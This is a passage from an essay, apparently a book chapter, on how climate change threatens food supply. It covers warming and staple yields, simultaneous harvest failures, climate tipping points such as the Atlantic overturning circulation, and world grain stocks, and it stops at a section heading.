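The worst case for people was rinderpest, a cattle virus that reached the Horn of Africa in 1887 and the Cape about a decade later. It killed around 90% of Ethiopia's cattle. Farmers lost the oxen that pulled their ploughs, drought and locusts followed, and by traditional estimates a third of the population died. But the Ethiopian state survived, and in 1896 it defeated an invading Italian army at Adwa. Rinderpest did so much harm because it directly killed the animals people ploughed with, milked and ate, rather than harming people through a cascade in the food web.

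## Warming and staple harvests

Warming harms staple crops as directly as rinderpest harmed Ethiopia's cattle. It can also damage harvests in many countries in the same year, which falling water tables and declining bee populations would not do.

### Heat, dry air and carbon dioxide

Crops grow better as the weather warms, up to a point. The economists Wolfram Schlenker and Michael Roberts found in 2009 that American maize yields rise with temperature up to 29°C and then fall steeply. They estimated that a full day at 40°C instead of 29°C cuts the year's yield by about 7%. Extreme heat stops flowers from setting grain and makes plants burn more of their sugar. Milder warming also does some harm, because plants ripen sooner and have less time to fill their grain.

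Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming. If it gains less moisture than that, it draws water out of leaves faster, so a crop can run short of water even in a year of normal rain. The vapour pressure deficit is the gap between the moisture in the air and the most it could hold. When this gap widens, plants close the pores in their leaves, which saves water but shuts out the carbon dioxide they need to grow. Humid air eases the strain on crops but also encourages fungal diseases.

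Extra carbon dioxide helps wheat, rice and soya to grow. Maize gains little unless it is short of water, because its leaves already concentrate the gas. In 2021, Elizabeth Ainsworth and Stephen Long reviewed three decades of open-air experiments and found that adding roughly 200 parts per million raised the yields of crops like wheat and rice by about 18% if they had plenty of water and fertiliser. However, *Interlinkages between Climate Change and Food Systems*, a review of research on child malnutrition, notes that extra carbon dioxide makes wheat and rice less nutritious by lowering their protein. In 2014, Samuel Myers and colleagues put the drop at about 6% for wheat and 8% for rice.

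### Two ways of projecting yields

To build statistical models, researchers collect yields from many districts over several decades, remove the upward trend that comes from better farming, and measure how the remaining ups and downs followed the weather. Crop simulations calculate how much light the leaves catch and how much water and nitrogen the roots take up on each day of the season, then work out how much grain the plant makes.

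Statistical models based on past harvests reflect both how farmers responded to bad weather and the damage from pests that came with it. But past records contain few summers as hot as those expected later this century. Carbon dioxide has also risen steadily while seed has improved and fertiliser use has grown, so its effect is hard to separate out. Simulations can include carbon dioxide and unprecedented heat, but modellers have to guess how farmers would respond, and most simulations leave out pests and storms.

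*New science of climate change impacts on agriculture* pooled 1,010 estimates of both kinds in 2017. Without the effects of higher carbon dioxide or adaptation, warming lowered the yields of all four staples almost everywhere, with larger losses in places that were already hot.

### Losses so far

In *Global wheat yields would be '10%' higher without climate change*, Dwyer (2025) reports a study by David Lobell and Stefania Di Tommaso of Stanford University. They used crop models to estimate yields with and without the changes in temperature, rainfall and air dryness between 1974 and 2023. Climate change had made wheat yields 8 to 12% lower than they would otherwise have been, barley 12 to 14% lower and maize 4% lower. Stanford (2025) announced losses of 4 to 13% for "the world's five major crops", but the results for soya varied widely and the effect on rice was close to zero.

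World wheat yields rose despite these losses, from about 1.7 tonnes a hectare in the mid-1970s to about 3.6 in 2023. If warming reduced the 2023 yield by 10%, it would otherwise have been about 4.0 tonnes.

These loss estimates also exclude the benefit of extra carbon dioxide. Lobell and Di Tommaso think the damage to wheat, maize and barley probably exceeded that benefit, while soya and rice had net gains of more than 4%. The net loss for wheat is therefore smaller than 10%.

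They found, however, that the air across much of the temperate world dried out faster than most climate models had simulated. In many maize-growing areas of Europe, China, Argentina and Africa, it dried faster than in any of the models. They also found that most of the maize and soya land in the United States warmed less than farmland elsewhere, for reasons that scientists still debate. The United States grows almost a third of the world's maize, so losses could grow quickly if its farmland started to warm faster.

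### Calories lost per degree

*Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation* (Hultgren et al., 2025) is the largest study of how further warming will affect harvests. It uses yields from 12,658 regions in 54 countries for maize, soya, rice, wheat, cassava and sorghum, which supply two-thirds of the world's crop calories. It estimates that each extra degree of global warming cuts production by 550 trillion kilocalories a year. This is equivalent to 120 kilocalories per person per day, or 4.4% of recommended consumption.

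Most earlier researchers had assumed that farmers would adapt perfectly or not at all. Hultgren and colleagues tried to measure adaptation. They could not observe each farmer's decisions, so they assumed that farmers with similar climates, incomes and irrigation adapt similarly. If an extra hot day does less harm in places that are used to heat, the difference measures how much farmers there have adapted.

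Under high emissions, adaptation and rising incomes offset 23% of the losses in 2050 and 34% by the end of the century. Under moderate emissions, which are closer to current policies, they offset only 6% and 12%. These figures include changes farmers already make, such as switching varieties or planting earlier, but not crops nobody has bred yet or new fields further north, so they probably understate how much people could adapt.

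The biggest projected losses are in today's breadbaskets, where farmers have little experience of heat. Under very high emissions, maize yields are projected to fall by 45% in the United States by 2100, and soya yields by about half. Rice does best, partly because it benefits from warmer nights, according to the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *Climate change cuts global crop yields, even when farmers adapt*. However, Shaobing Peng and colleagues found in 2004 that rice yields on a research farm in the Philippines fell by about 10% for each degree of night-time warming. Warmer nights may help rice in cool places but harm it in hot ones.

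Solomon Hsiang, a senior member of the team, compared 3°C of warming to everyone on the planet "giving up breakfast". The comparison overstates the effect on meals, because livestock eat more than a third of the world's crop calories.

### Why the estimates differ

*A global dataset for the projected impacts of climate change* (2022) combines the results of many crop simulations. The table shows the dataset's projections, which assume no adaptation, alongside Lobell and Di Tommaso's estimates for the past half-century.

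| Crop | Effect of climate trends, 1974–2023 | Simulated change per 1°C (median) | Middle half of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | −8 to −12% | −3.7% | −10.9 to +2.3% |
| Maize | −4% | −7.1% | −18.1 to −1.1% |
| Rice | −3 to +1% | −2.3% | −7.1 to +2.7% |
| Soya | −2 to −8% | −4.0% | −16.9 to +6.3% |

The medians are close to Hultgren's 4.4%, but the spread is very wide. In the simulations, adaptation cuts the overall median loss from 6.2% to 1.6%, or by about three-quarters, compared with a third at most in Hultgren's data. I would trust the measured figure more as a guide to what farmers do now, since the simulated one depends on the modellers' choices.

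Projections differ most for wheat. In 2021 Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues ran a dozen crop models with the latest climate projections. Under the highest emissions scenario, which climate modellers have since dropped as implausible, they projected maize yields 24% lower at the end of the century, where the previous generation of models had projected a 1% gain. They projected wheat yields 18% higher, because of extra carbon dioxide and better growing weather in the far north. Hultgren and colleagues project wheat losses of 15 to 40% in most of the main growing regions under similar emissions. Over the past half-century, warming probably reduced wheat yields more than extra carbon dioxide raised them, which supports the projections of losses but does not show how large future losses will be.

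### Lower than it would have been

The Stanford school reports that climate change will lower yields by 8% by 2050, whatever happens to emissions. By 2100 the loss is 11% if emissions fall rapidly to net zero and 24% if they keep rising. At the average loss of 4.4% per degree, the roughly 1.1°C of warming expected between 2001–2010 and 2050 would lower yields by only about 5%.

All of these percentages compare the future with an imaginary future that has no further warming. To compare it with today, suppose that better farming keeps raising staple yields by 1% a year, as it has recently. Over the 24 years to 2050, yields would grow by 27%. Taking off 8% for warming gives:

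1.01²⁴ × 0.92 ≈ 1.17

A hectare would then produce 17% more than it does now, but 8% less than it would without warming. The UN expects the population to grow by about 16% over the same period. Demand for food should grow faster, by about 30% at the FAO's projected rate of 1.1% a year, because people are expected to eat more meat. The table is based on a constant area of farmland.

| Yearly growth before warming | Loss to warming by 2050 | Yield against today | Harvest per person | Harvest against expected demand |
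|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | +27% | +9% | −2% |
| 1% | 5% | +21% | +4% | −7% |
| 1% | 8% | +17% | No change | −10% |
| 0.5% | 8% | +4% | −11% | −20% |

The 1% growth rate already includes the damage from recent warming, so the middle rows count some of it twice. Even the UN Environment Programme's figure of a 14% loss would leave yields about 9% above today's. Yields in 2050 would be below today's only if the loss from warming exceeded 21%.

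Slower progress in farming would matter more than the difference between a 5% and an 8% loss, as the last row shows. In 2012 Deepak Ray and colleagues found that yields had stagnated, fallen or never improved on 24 to 39% of the land growing the four staples. If that spread, warming would reduce yields that had stopped rising.

Warming also adds to the slower food losses from soil erosion, groundwater depletion and pollinator decline. The deliberately pessimistic estimate of those losses left 8% less food per person in 2060. A further 10% loss to warming by then would bring the total reduction to about 17%. Feeding less grain to animals could free up more food than that, but covering the loss would take much of it.

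### Stuck winds and warm seas

Warming could also cause harvests to fail in several breadbaskets in the same year. A bad harvest in one region usually coincides with decent ones elsewhere. In 2012, drought cut the American maize harvest by 13%, but the world harvest fell by only about 1%.

The jet stream, a band of fast wind high above the middle latitudes, can affect harvests in several regions at once. It bends north and south in waves, which normally drift and bring changeable weather. Sometimes large waves stall, leaving some regions under hot, dry air for weeks while others get constant rain. When five or seven waves circle the northern hemisphere, they tend to settle in the same positions each time, and several of those positions are over farmland.

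Kornhuber, Lesk and colleagues (2023), in *Risks of synchronized low yields are underestimated*, examined how harvests varied with these patterns between 1960 and 2014. In years with more than one seven-wave episode, wheat and maize yields were about 7% below normal in East Asia and 6% below in North America. North America and western Europe had below-trend yields together in 6 of the 15 years with repeated episodes (40%) and 5 of the 20 years with none (25%).

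With so few years, luck could explain much of that gap, and "below trend" includes harvests that were only slightly poor. More troubling, crop simulations driven by climate models showed almost no average loss from seven-wave episodes, while real yields fell by about 3%. Projections that rely on these models may therefore understate the risk of simultaneous failures. However, Kornhuber and colleagues found no trend in how often the waves occurred and no consistent strengthening in a hotter future.

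In the summer of 2022 a meandering jet stream linked record heat in Europe, floods in Pakistan and a long heatwave in China, according to *Record-breaking emergence of upstream-downstream zonal-consistent variation in the Eurasian jet axis*. War was also disrupting farming in Ukraine, yet the world's cereal harvest fell by only about 1%.

El Niño links harvests across the tropics by shifting rainfall. It often brings drought to southern Africa, India and South East Asia but extra rain to Argentina, so its effects partly cancel out. *Shifting dominant periods in extreme climate impacts under global warming* (Zantout, Balkovic and colleagues, 2025) simulated crop failures in a climate without human influence. On 28% of the affected cropland, failures recurred regularly, mostly every 7 to 13 years, probably because of El Niño and similar cycles. But the total area of failed crops worldwide hardly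 followed El Niño.

The yearly chance of bad weather for maize in every breadbasket at once has already risen slightly, from 0.8% to 1.1%, according to an analysis of the years 1961 to 2016 cited in *Weather Extremes Shock Maize Production*.

### From 7% to 86%

The most quoted figures on simultaneous harvest failures come from Tigchelaar, Battisti and colleagues (2018), in *Future warming increases probability of globally synchronized maize production shocks*. They built statistical models of maize yields in seven kinds of growing region, then added 2°C or 4°C of warming to recent temperatures. The table gives the annual chance that yields in a country's most productive area fall more than 10% below their 1999–2008 average.

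| Country | Recent climate | 2°C warmer | 4°C warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 69% | 100% |
| Brazil | 1% | 39% | 91% |
| Argentina | 3% | 50% | 97% |
| Ukraine | 3% | 52% | 98% |
| All four together | 0% | 7% | 86% |

The last row comes from multiplying the four countries' chances, for example 0.69 × 0.39 × 0.50 × 0.52 ≈ 0.07. This assumes that weather in one country is unrelated to weather in the others, so jet-stream links could make the true chance higher.

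These results apply to the four biggest maize exporters, which account for 87% of exports. Kemp and colleagues mistakenly cite them as applying to the four biggest producers, with 87% of production. For those producers, which include China instead of Ukraine, the figures are almost the same, at 6% and 87%.

Three features of the study make the numbers less alarming than they look:

- Tigchelaar and colleagues measured warming from 1980–1999, when the planet was already about 0.6°C above its pre-industrial temperature. Their 2°C is therefore about 2.6°C on the usual scale, which the world would reach around 2070 on its present trend. Their 4°C is about 4.6°C, well above the middle projection for 2100 even if governments abandoned their climate policies.
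- They assumed that breeders make no progress on heat tolerance.
- At 4°C, average American production falls by 46%. The 86% therefore mostly describes permanently lower yields, which would arrive over decades, and not a sudden shock in an otherwise normal year.

A 7% yearly chance is still serious, because it means a better than even chance of at least one such year in a decade. The four exporters grow about half of the world's maize. Losing a tenth of their crop would remove about 5% of the world's maize and 2% of its cereals, but a much larger share of the maize that importing countries can buy.

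### Newer estimates

*Global record-shattering breadbasket droughts emerge from moderately extreme regional events* (Li, Zscheischler and Bevacqua, 2026) examines droughts across the six main maize regions, counting one as record-shattering if the share of maize land affected beats the previous record by at least 5%. Under an intermediate scenario close to current policies, the chance of at least one such drought is about 28% between 2026 and 2055, and 52% by 2099. Without long-term drying, the chance by 2055 would be about 3%.

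About 73% of the global droughts came from fairly bad droughts in several regions in the same year, with no record-shattering drought in any single region. The increase came mainly from drying in Brazil, Europe and the United States, while Argentina, China and India changed little and could make up some of the shortfall. Li and colleagues measured moisture in the top 10 cm of soil, not harvests, so irrigation and deeper water could reduce the damage to harvests, and a heatwave during flowering could make it much worse.

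Climate models also disagree widely about drought. Bevacqua, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Moderate global warming does not rule out extreme global climate outcomes*, compared 42 of them at 2°C of warming above pre-industrial levels. In some, droughts that used to occur in one year out of five occurred in more than 70% of years across the breadbaskets, while in others their frequency did not change. Ten of the models projected more drought at 2°C than the average model does at 4°C. Nobody yet knows whether those ten are realistic, which matters because the world will probably reach 2°C around 2050.

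Some regional results are milder. *Future projections of European maize yields using AquaCrop* projects that, under fairly high emissions, yields would vary more from year to year, but failures (less than 4 tonnes a hectare) would not become substantially more common. Growing more maize further north could reduce them. The simulation mainly covers water shortage and leaves out heatwaves and pests.

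### The harvests of 2025 and 2026

Farmers harvested a record 3,043 million tonnes of cereals in 2025, 6.1% more than in 2024, according to MercoPress' *FAO expects world cereal output and trade projected to decline* (2026). The planet was then about 1.4°C warmer than before industrialisation. In late May 2026 the FAO forecast a harvest of 2,982 million tonnes for that year. By December it had raised its forecast to 3,000 million, despite the fertiliser shock and an El Niño.

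Weather did some damage to harvests in 2026. The FAO cut its maize forecast by more than 4 million tonnes in a month because of poor yields in the European Union and the United States, according to the Chinese news report *联合国粮农组织：11月全球食品价格指数环比下降1.3%* (李, 2026). FAO's *World Food Situation* (2026) forecasts a 2.5% fall in the rice harvest, the first in four seasons, because of low profits for farmers and bad weather linked to El Niño.

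The FAO expects cereal stocks to grow by 1.8% by the end of the 2026/27 season, to 32.4% of a year's use. That is nearly four months' supply, but China holds more than half of the world's grain stocks and exports little of them.

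## Tipping points in ecosystems and ocean currents

Most projections of future harvests assume that each extra bit of warming does a bit more damage. Beyond a tipping point, a reef, forest or ocean current could keep changing after the warming stops, and farmers might face a climate nobody had planned for.

### Why a system tips and doesn't tip back

In a shallow lake, underwater plants hold down the mud and take up nutrients, which keeps the water clear enough for sunlight to reach them. Fertiliser washing in from nearby fields feeds algae that cloud the water. The plants cope for years, until too little light reaches the bottom and they start to die. Waves then stir up the bare mud, which blocks more light and kills more plants. Each loss of plants now causes at least as large a further loss, and the lake soon turns murky.

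Cutting fertiliser back to its level just before the change doesn't clear the water, because the plants that kept it clear are gone. Plants disappeared from much of Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands around 1970 and spread again only in the 1990s, after phosphorus in the water had fallen to roughly half the level at which they had disappeared.

The date when a system crosses its threshold is a poor guide to how long the change will take. An ice cube and an ice sheet both start to melt once the air is warm enough, but the cube lasts an hour and the sheet lasts thousands of years. If the planet cooled again soon enough, a slow system might survive crossing its threshold when a fast one would not.

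The table shows suggested thresholds, measured as warming above pre-industrial levels. Most come from a 2022 review led by the climate scientist David Armstrong McKay, and the figure for reefs is a 2025 update. The first four durations are from the UK government's security assessment, which did not cover ice sheets or ocean currents, and the others are from the 2022 review.

| System | Suggested threshold (range) | Time the change would take |
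|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.2°C (1–1.5°C) | 10 years |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C (2–6°C), or less with more clearing | 50–100 years |
| Boreal forests, southern edge | 4°C (1.4–5°C) | 40–100 years |
| Himalayan and other mountain glaciers | 2°C (1.5–3°C) | 50–1,000 years |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1–3°C) | 500–13,000 years |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3°C) | 1,000–15,000 years |
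| Deep mixing in the Labrador and Irminger Seas | 1.8°C (1.1–3.8°C) | 5–50 years |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4°C (1.4–8°C) | 15–300 years |

### Coral reefs

Corals get most of their food from algae that live in their tissues. When the water stays unusually hot for several weeks, corals expel the algae and turn white, and many then starve. Reefs need a decade or more to recover, and heatwaves now often return sooner than that.

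The Global Tipping Points Report 2025, written by a large international team of scientists and summarised by the National Oceanography Centre (2025), claims that reefs have passed their threshold. Warming had already passed the central estimate of that threshold, 1.2°C, by the team's previous report in 2023. According to a Global Tipping Points Q&A, the team was not sure then that warming was so close to the upper estimate of 1.5°C. More than 80% of the world's reefs were also exposed to bleaching-level heat between 2023 and 2025.

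Some reef scientists think this is too bleak. Peter Mumby of the University of Queensland told the Guardian in 2025 that corals might adapt and that some reefs could remain viable even at 2°C of warming.

Losing coral reefs would have a tiny effect on the world's calorie supply, because reefs supply perhaps 2 to 5% of the wild fish catch and wild fish provide about 1% of calories at most. Fish catches can also survive the loss of coral. Heat killed about 90% of the coral around the inner islands of Seychelles in 1998, but James Robinson and colleagues found in 2019 that the total catch had held steady or risen because seaweed-eating fish multiplied, though it had become less predictable. Islanders who depend on reefs for food, income and protection from waves could still lose a great deal.

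### The Amazon

Amazon trees draw water from the soil and release it as vapour, which falls as rain further west and south. Clearing trees therefore dries the forest downwind, which makes fires more likely and kills more trees.

According to the UK government, people have cleared 17% of the Amazon rainforest, and it is likely to collapse once 20 to 25% is cleared if warming and fires continue. These percentages come from a 2018 editorial by Thomas Lovejoy and Carlos Nobre. Earlier simulations had put the threshold at about 40% for clearing alone, and Lovejoy and Nobre lowered it to allow for warming and fire. Their estimate is an expert judgement, and the real threshold could be well above or below it.

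Brazil, which has about 60% of the Amazon forest, cleared some 5,800 square kilometres in the year to July 2025, about a fifth of the 2004 figure. If all the Amazon countries together cleared 10,000 square kilometres a year, the share of the forest cleared would reach 20% in the mid-2040s. Fire also damages the forest, and in the drought year of 2024 it burned about 33,000 square kilometres. Bernardo Flores and colleagues estimated that year that by 2050 between 10 and 47% of the forest would face combined stresses that could make it tip locally.

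The Amazon could shift to a different state faster than its size suggests. In 2020, Gregory Cooper and colleagues compared 42 past ecosystem shifts and found that large systems change faster relative to their size than small ones. Extending this pattern to the Amazon gave an estimate of 49 years for such a shift. This extrapolates far beyond the data, since only four of the 42 shifts were on land.

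Farmers would feel the drying before the forest had gone. Brazil grows about 40% of the world's soya, and many of its farmers plant maize straight after the soya harvest, which works only if the rainy season lasts long enough. In 2015, Dominick Spracklen and Luis Garcia-Carreras pooled climate simulations and estimated that deforestation up to 2010 had already reduced rainfall across the Amazon basin by about 1.8%. They estimated that the reduction would reach about 8% by 2050 if deforestation returned to its pace of the early 2000s. These averages don't show when the rain falls, and a late start to the wet season can make a farmer lose the whole second crop.

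### Northern forests, mountain ice and rising seas

Boreal forests cover much of Canada and Russia. Warming dries them and helps fires and bark beetles spread, and grassland may replace trees along their southern edge. In 2023, fires burned about 15 million hectares in Canada, more than twice the previous record. Smoke and extra carbon dioxide would harm people elsewhere, but few crops grow in or near these forests. Armstrong McKay's review estimated that losing the trees along the southern edge would slightly cool the planet, because snow on open ground reflects more sunlight than dark trees.

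Himalayan glaciers matter more for food because they feed rivers used for irrigation. The International Centre for Integrated Mountain Development projected in 2023 that glaciers in the region would lose 30 to 50% of their volume by 2100 at 1.5 to 2°C of warming. Melting ice adds water to the rivers at first, but the flow from glaciers is likely to peak around mid-century. The monsoon supplies most of the water in the Ganges, while the Indus depends heavily on melting snow and ice. Hester Biemans and colleagues estimated in 2019 that meltwater in the two river basins grows enough food for 38 million people, about 0.5% of humanity. Many of them live in Pakistan, where losing that meltwater could contribute to a local collapse.

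Sea level will probably be about 20 cm higher in 2050 than in 2000. Over many centuries, Greenland's ice could raise it by around 7 metres and West Antarctica's by 3 metres or more. Higher seas push salt into low-lying rice fields. The Mekong Delta, which grows about 3% of the world's rice, lies less than a metre above the sea on average, and pumping groundwater makes much of it sink faster than the sea rises. Vietnam could slow the sinking within decades by pumping less.

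### How the Atlantic circulation works

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, carries warm, salty water north near the surface. In the seas around Greenland and Iceland the water loses heat to the air, becomes denser and sinks, then flows back south at depth. The circulation moves about 17 million cubic metres of water a second, some 80 times the flow of the Amazon, and helps to keep north-western Europe mild.

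Two feedbacks could shut down the Atlantic overturning circulation. The first involves salt, which makes water denser. If the circulation weakens, it carries less salt north, so the surface water there becomes lighter and sinks less, which weakens the circulation further. The second involves deep mixing, when winter cooling makes surface water dense enough to mix hundreds of metres down. The northern seas where this happens gain more fresh water from rain and snow than they lose to evaporation. Without deep mixing, that fresh water collects in a light surface layer, which makes mixing harder the next winter.

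Oceanographers have measured the whole Atlantic overturning circulation at 26°N only since 2004. It has weakened by about 0.8 million cubic metres a second per decade, but natural swings could explain the decline.

Rahmstorf and Caesar (2026), in *The AMOC is weakening*, argue that several weak clues add up to strong evidence of a slowdown since the mid-20th century. Replying to a reviewer, Stefan Rahmstorf gave an example with three independent sets of data, each suggesting a 75% chance that the circulation has slowed:

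0.75³ / (0.75³ + 0.25³) ≈ 0.96

The result depends on the clues being independent. If all three reflected the same patch of cold water south of Greenland, the chance would still be only 75%. Another reviewer thought the clues were probably related, objected that the paper left out contrary evidence, and recommended rejection.

*Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June workshop of 61 experts. Participants broadly agreed that the circulation will weaken as the planet warms. They disagreed most about whether it has already weakened, and also about whether realistic warming could make it tip.

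### Half as strong, or half a chance of collapse?

Climate models give very different forecasts of how much the Atlantic overturning circulation will weaken by 2100. Under medium emissions, they project an average weakening of 32%, with a range from a 69% weakening to a slight strengthening. Researchers try to narrow this range by giving more weight to the models that best match measurements of today's ocean. David Bonan and colleagues did so in 2025 and projected a weakening of 18 to 43% across all emissions scenarios. In April 2026, Valentin Portmann and colleagues used more kinds of measurement and a different statistical method, and projected 51%, plus or minus 8 percentage points, under medium emissions.

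Several news outlets reported the 51% as a 50% chance of collapse, according to Armstrong McKay's *Is the AMOC closer to collapse than thought?* (climatetippingpoints.info, 2026). Rahmstorf's similar figure for the chance of a shutdown was his own judgement and also covers the period after 2100. Portmann told Science News that most of the uncertainty comes from differences between models rather than from future emissions (*The outlook for a climate-regulating ocean current is…not good*).

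In *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse*, Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues (2025) looked at the few models that researchers had run past 2100. Whenever the overturning flow had dropped below about 10 million cubic metres a second by 2100, it later shut down. They then counted how many of the shorter runs were also heading below that level.

| Emissions | Longer runs that shut down | Estimated share of all models that would |
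|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 of 9 models | 25% |
| Medium | 2 of 14 runs of one model, none of 5 of another | 37% |
| High | 9 of 9 models | 70% |

These figures are shares of models, not probabilities for the real ocean. The models leave out meltwater from Greenland, which would weaken the circulation further. But many of them share code and faults, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than it looks. In the runs where the circulation shut down, deep mixing failed around the middle of this century, but the circulation did not shut down until after 2100. Rahmstorf says in a statement from PIK, the Potsdam climate research institute, that the currents wind down 50 to 100 years after the tipping point.

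### How fast, as well as how far

van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, found that the speed of warming may matter as much as its amount. In their model, carbon dioxide rose by 0.5 parts per million a year in one run, and the circulation was still stable at 5.5°C. When it rose by 2.5 parts per million a year, close to the present 2.6, collapse began at 2°C. With slow warming, the deep ocean had time to warm along with the surface, and evaporation made the Atlantic saltier. With fast warming, the surface water became too light to sink.

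If this is right, a single temperature threshold for the circulation makes little sense, and slowing emissions helps even if the world eventually gets just as hot. However, the result depends on a correction to the model. The model's circulation tips only with about 65 times Greenland's present melt. The researchers consider this unrealistically stable, so they added nearly that much fresh water to every run. Under medium emissions, the circulation began to collapse around 2110 with the full correction, but recovered when less than half as much fresh water was added.

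In other models, the Atlantic overturning circulation is more resilient. *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (Baker, Bell and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models with extreme levels of greenhouse gases or fresh water. The circulation never stopped completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept pulling deep water to the surface. Part of the disagreement is over definitions, since Drijfhout and colleagues count a weak, shallow remnant as a shutdown and Baker and colleagues do not. In the model used in *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the circulation weakened to collapse levels but recovered promptly when the planet cooled.

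Measuring the strength of the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) may not show whether it will recover or collapse. Börner, von der Heydt and colleagues (2026), in *Critical ocean physics on the edge of AMOC instability*, started one ocean model from two similar states, with flows of 7.6 and 7.2 million cubic metres a second. Both flows dropped below 4 million within five years, and then one recovered and the other collapsed. They suggest watching whether the exchange of heat and fresh water with the air makes the northern surface water lighter or heavier overall. Their model kept the air and sea ice fixed, so this indicator needs testing in fuller models.

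Some researchers have tried to calculate from past records when the Atlantic overturning circulation will collapse, because a system near its tipping point should recover more slowly from small disturbances. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used sea temperatures since 1870 to predict a collapse around mid-century, with a range of 2025 to 2095. Their date deserves little weight, because Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues showed in 2024 that equally reasonable choices of data and method gave dates from 2050 to 8065. The experts at the June workshop also agreed that such signals are not yet reliable enough for real-world use.

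### What a shutdown would do to farming

If the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) nearly stopped under medium emissions, northern Europe would become colder even though the planet would be warmer, according to simulations in van Westen and Baatsen (2025), *European Temperature Extremes Under Different AMOC Scenarios*. In one winter in ten, the coldest temperatures would approach −20°C in London and fall to about −48°C in Oslo (Carbon Brief, *Ocean current collapse could trigger profound cooling in northern Europe*). Winter sea ice could reach parts of Britain and the Netherlands (Utrecht University, *What will happen to Europe if the Gulf Stream weakens significantly?*). Under high emissions, warming would outweigh the cooling.

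Changes in rainfall would affect more people. The tropical rain belt would move south, and *Opportunities for Earth Observation to Inform Risk Management for Ocean Tipping Points* lists less rain in the Sahel, South Asia and part of the Amazon among the expected effects. It also notes that few researchers have studied the consequences for particular industries in detail.

*Communities, economies and displacement* (Global Tipping Points, 2023) describes a scenario in which the areas suitable for growing wheat and maize each shrink by nearly half, and Britain and Ireland lose most of their arable farming. Tim Lenton, who worked on a similar calculation for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, told the University of Exeter that a shutdown doubled the harm that 2.5°C of warming would do to these crops.

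Losing half the suitable land would not necessarily halve the harvest, because farmers don't plant all the land that suits wheat and could switch to hardier crops such as barley, rye and potatoes. If the world did lose half its wheat and maize, it would lose about a billion tonnes, or a third of all cereals. Spread over 50 years, the loss would be about 0.8% a year. Staple yields have been growing by 1% a year, so the loss would cancel most of that growth. Some countries would lose their farming altogether while others gained. This is the only system in the table whose failure could plausibly remove such a large share of the world's staple crops.

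### Are the thresholds real?

In 2020, Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues looked for thresholds in 4,601 field experiments on ecosystems and rarely found any. Damage mostly grew steadily with the pressure on the ecosystem, which fits the gradual losses in the grassland experiments. This is good evidence against assuming that every ecosystem has a tipping point. But field plots are too small to change their own rainfall, as the Amazon does, so these experiments are weak evidence about the Amazon. Robert Kopp and colleagues argued in 2024 that talk of tipping points lumps together very different processes and can distract people from the damage that ordinary warming does.

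The dispute over how sharp thresholds are matters less for food than it may seem. A gradual loss of the Atlantic circulation as the planet warmed would leave European farms as cold as a loss caused by passing a tipping point, but cooling the planet could reverse the gradual loss.

### Can one shift set off another?

Meltwater from Greenland weakens the Atlantic circulation, and a weaker circulation changes where rain falls in the Amazon. In 2021, Nico Wunderling and colleagues modelled the links between the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the circulation and the rainforest. In about a third of their simulations, one system's tipping triggered another's at warming of up to 2°C. The model reduces each system to a single equation, and the chains took centuries or longer because the slow-melting ice sheets usually tipped first.

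Some tipping points would make others less likely. A shutdown of the Atlantic circulation would cool the north, which would make the loss of Greenland's ice, Arctic sea ice and northern permafrost less likely, as *Response of atmospheric pCO2 to a strong AMOC weakening* points out. Sacha Sinet and colleagues found in a simplified model in 2023 that meltwater from West Antarctica could help keep the Atlantic circulation going. Nobody has shown that the links between tipping points would cause a worldwide cascade, and they would have to act much faster than they do in these models to cause one by 2060.

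### What could reach the food supply before 2060

The Atlantic circulation could pass a point of no return before 2060, but most of the harm to harvests would come later. A failure of deep mixing in the Labrador and Irminger Seas is a nearer danger. Drijfhout and colleagues note that in many models this mixing fails by 2050, after which the northern Atlantic cools rapidly and European temperatures are affected, even where the wider circulation survives. Brazilian farmland could also partly dry out by then.

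Nobody has published a reliable estimate of these losses, but their likely scale is easy to work out. If the European Union and Britain lost a fifth of their wheat and Brazil lost a tenth of its soya and maize, the world would lose just under 2% of its cereals and soya. Brazil's losses would probably occur over many years, but Europe's could occur within a decade, on top of the usual effects of weather on harvests.

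## From failed harvests to famine

The world's cereal harvest fell by 1.7% in 2026, but farmers still grew slightly more than the world used. The 2007 harvest was a record, yet food prices rose so fast over the following months that an estimated 100 million people fell into extreme poverty, according to FAO economists (2026). Hunger therefore depends on more than the size of the harvest. Stored grain, trade, and grain diverted from animal feed and biofuel can all help make up for a poor harvest, and governments can strengthen or weaken these buffers.

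### Grain in store

The FAO forecasts imply that the world will have about 970 million tonnes of cereals in storage when the 2026/27 season ends. That is the low point of the year, because each country counts its stocks just before its new harvest.

China would probably keep the half it holds. The table uses forecasts from the September edition of AMIS's *Market Monitor* (2026), a bulletin that ten international organisations produce together.

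| Grain | World stocks (million tonnes) | Stocks outside China | Months of use they cover outside China | Share of the harvest that countries export |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 350 | 193 | 3.5 | 24% |
| Maize | 315 | 158 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Rice | 215 | 111 | 3.2 | 11% |

People can't eat all of this grain, because some must always be in ships, trucks and mills to keep supplies moving. In the 1970s the FAO put this working stock at about 12% of a year's use. Subtracting it leaves roughly 270 million tonnes of usable reserves outside China, including barley and other minor grains.

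The FAO explains that some of that grain is wheat piling up in Russia and Ukraine because the war is holding back their exports. This wheat makes the world total look healthier but doesn't help millers in Kenya. Still, exporters as a group went into 2026 well supplied. In a December 2025 forecast reposted by the Ukrainian Grain Association, the FAO expected their stocks to reach 22.3% of their combined domestic use and exports, the highest level since the early 1990s.

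### Feed, fuel and waste

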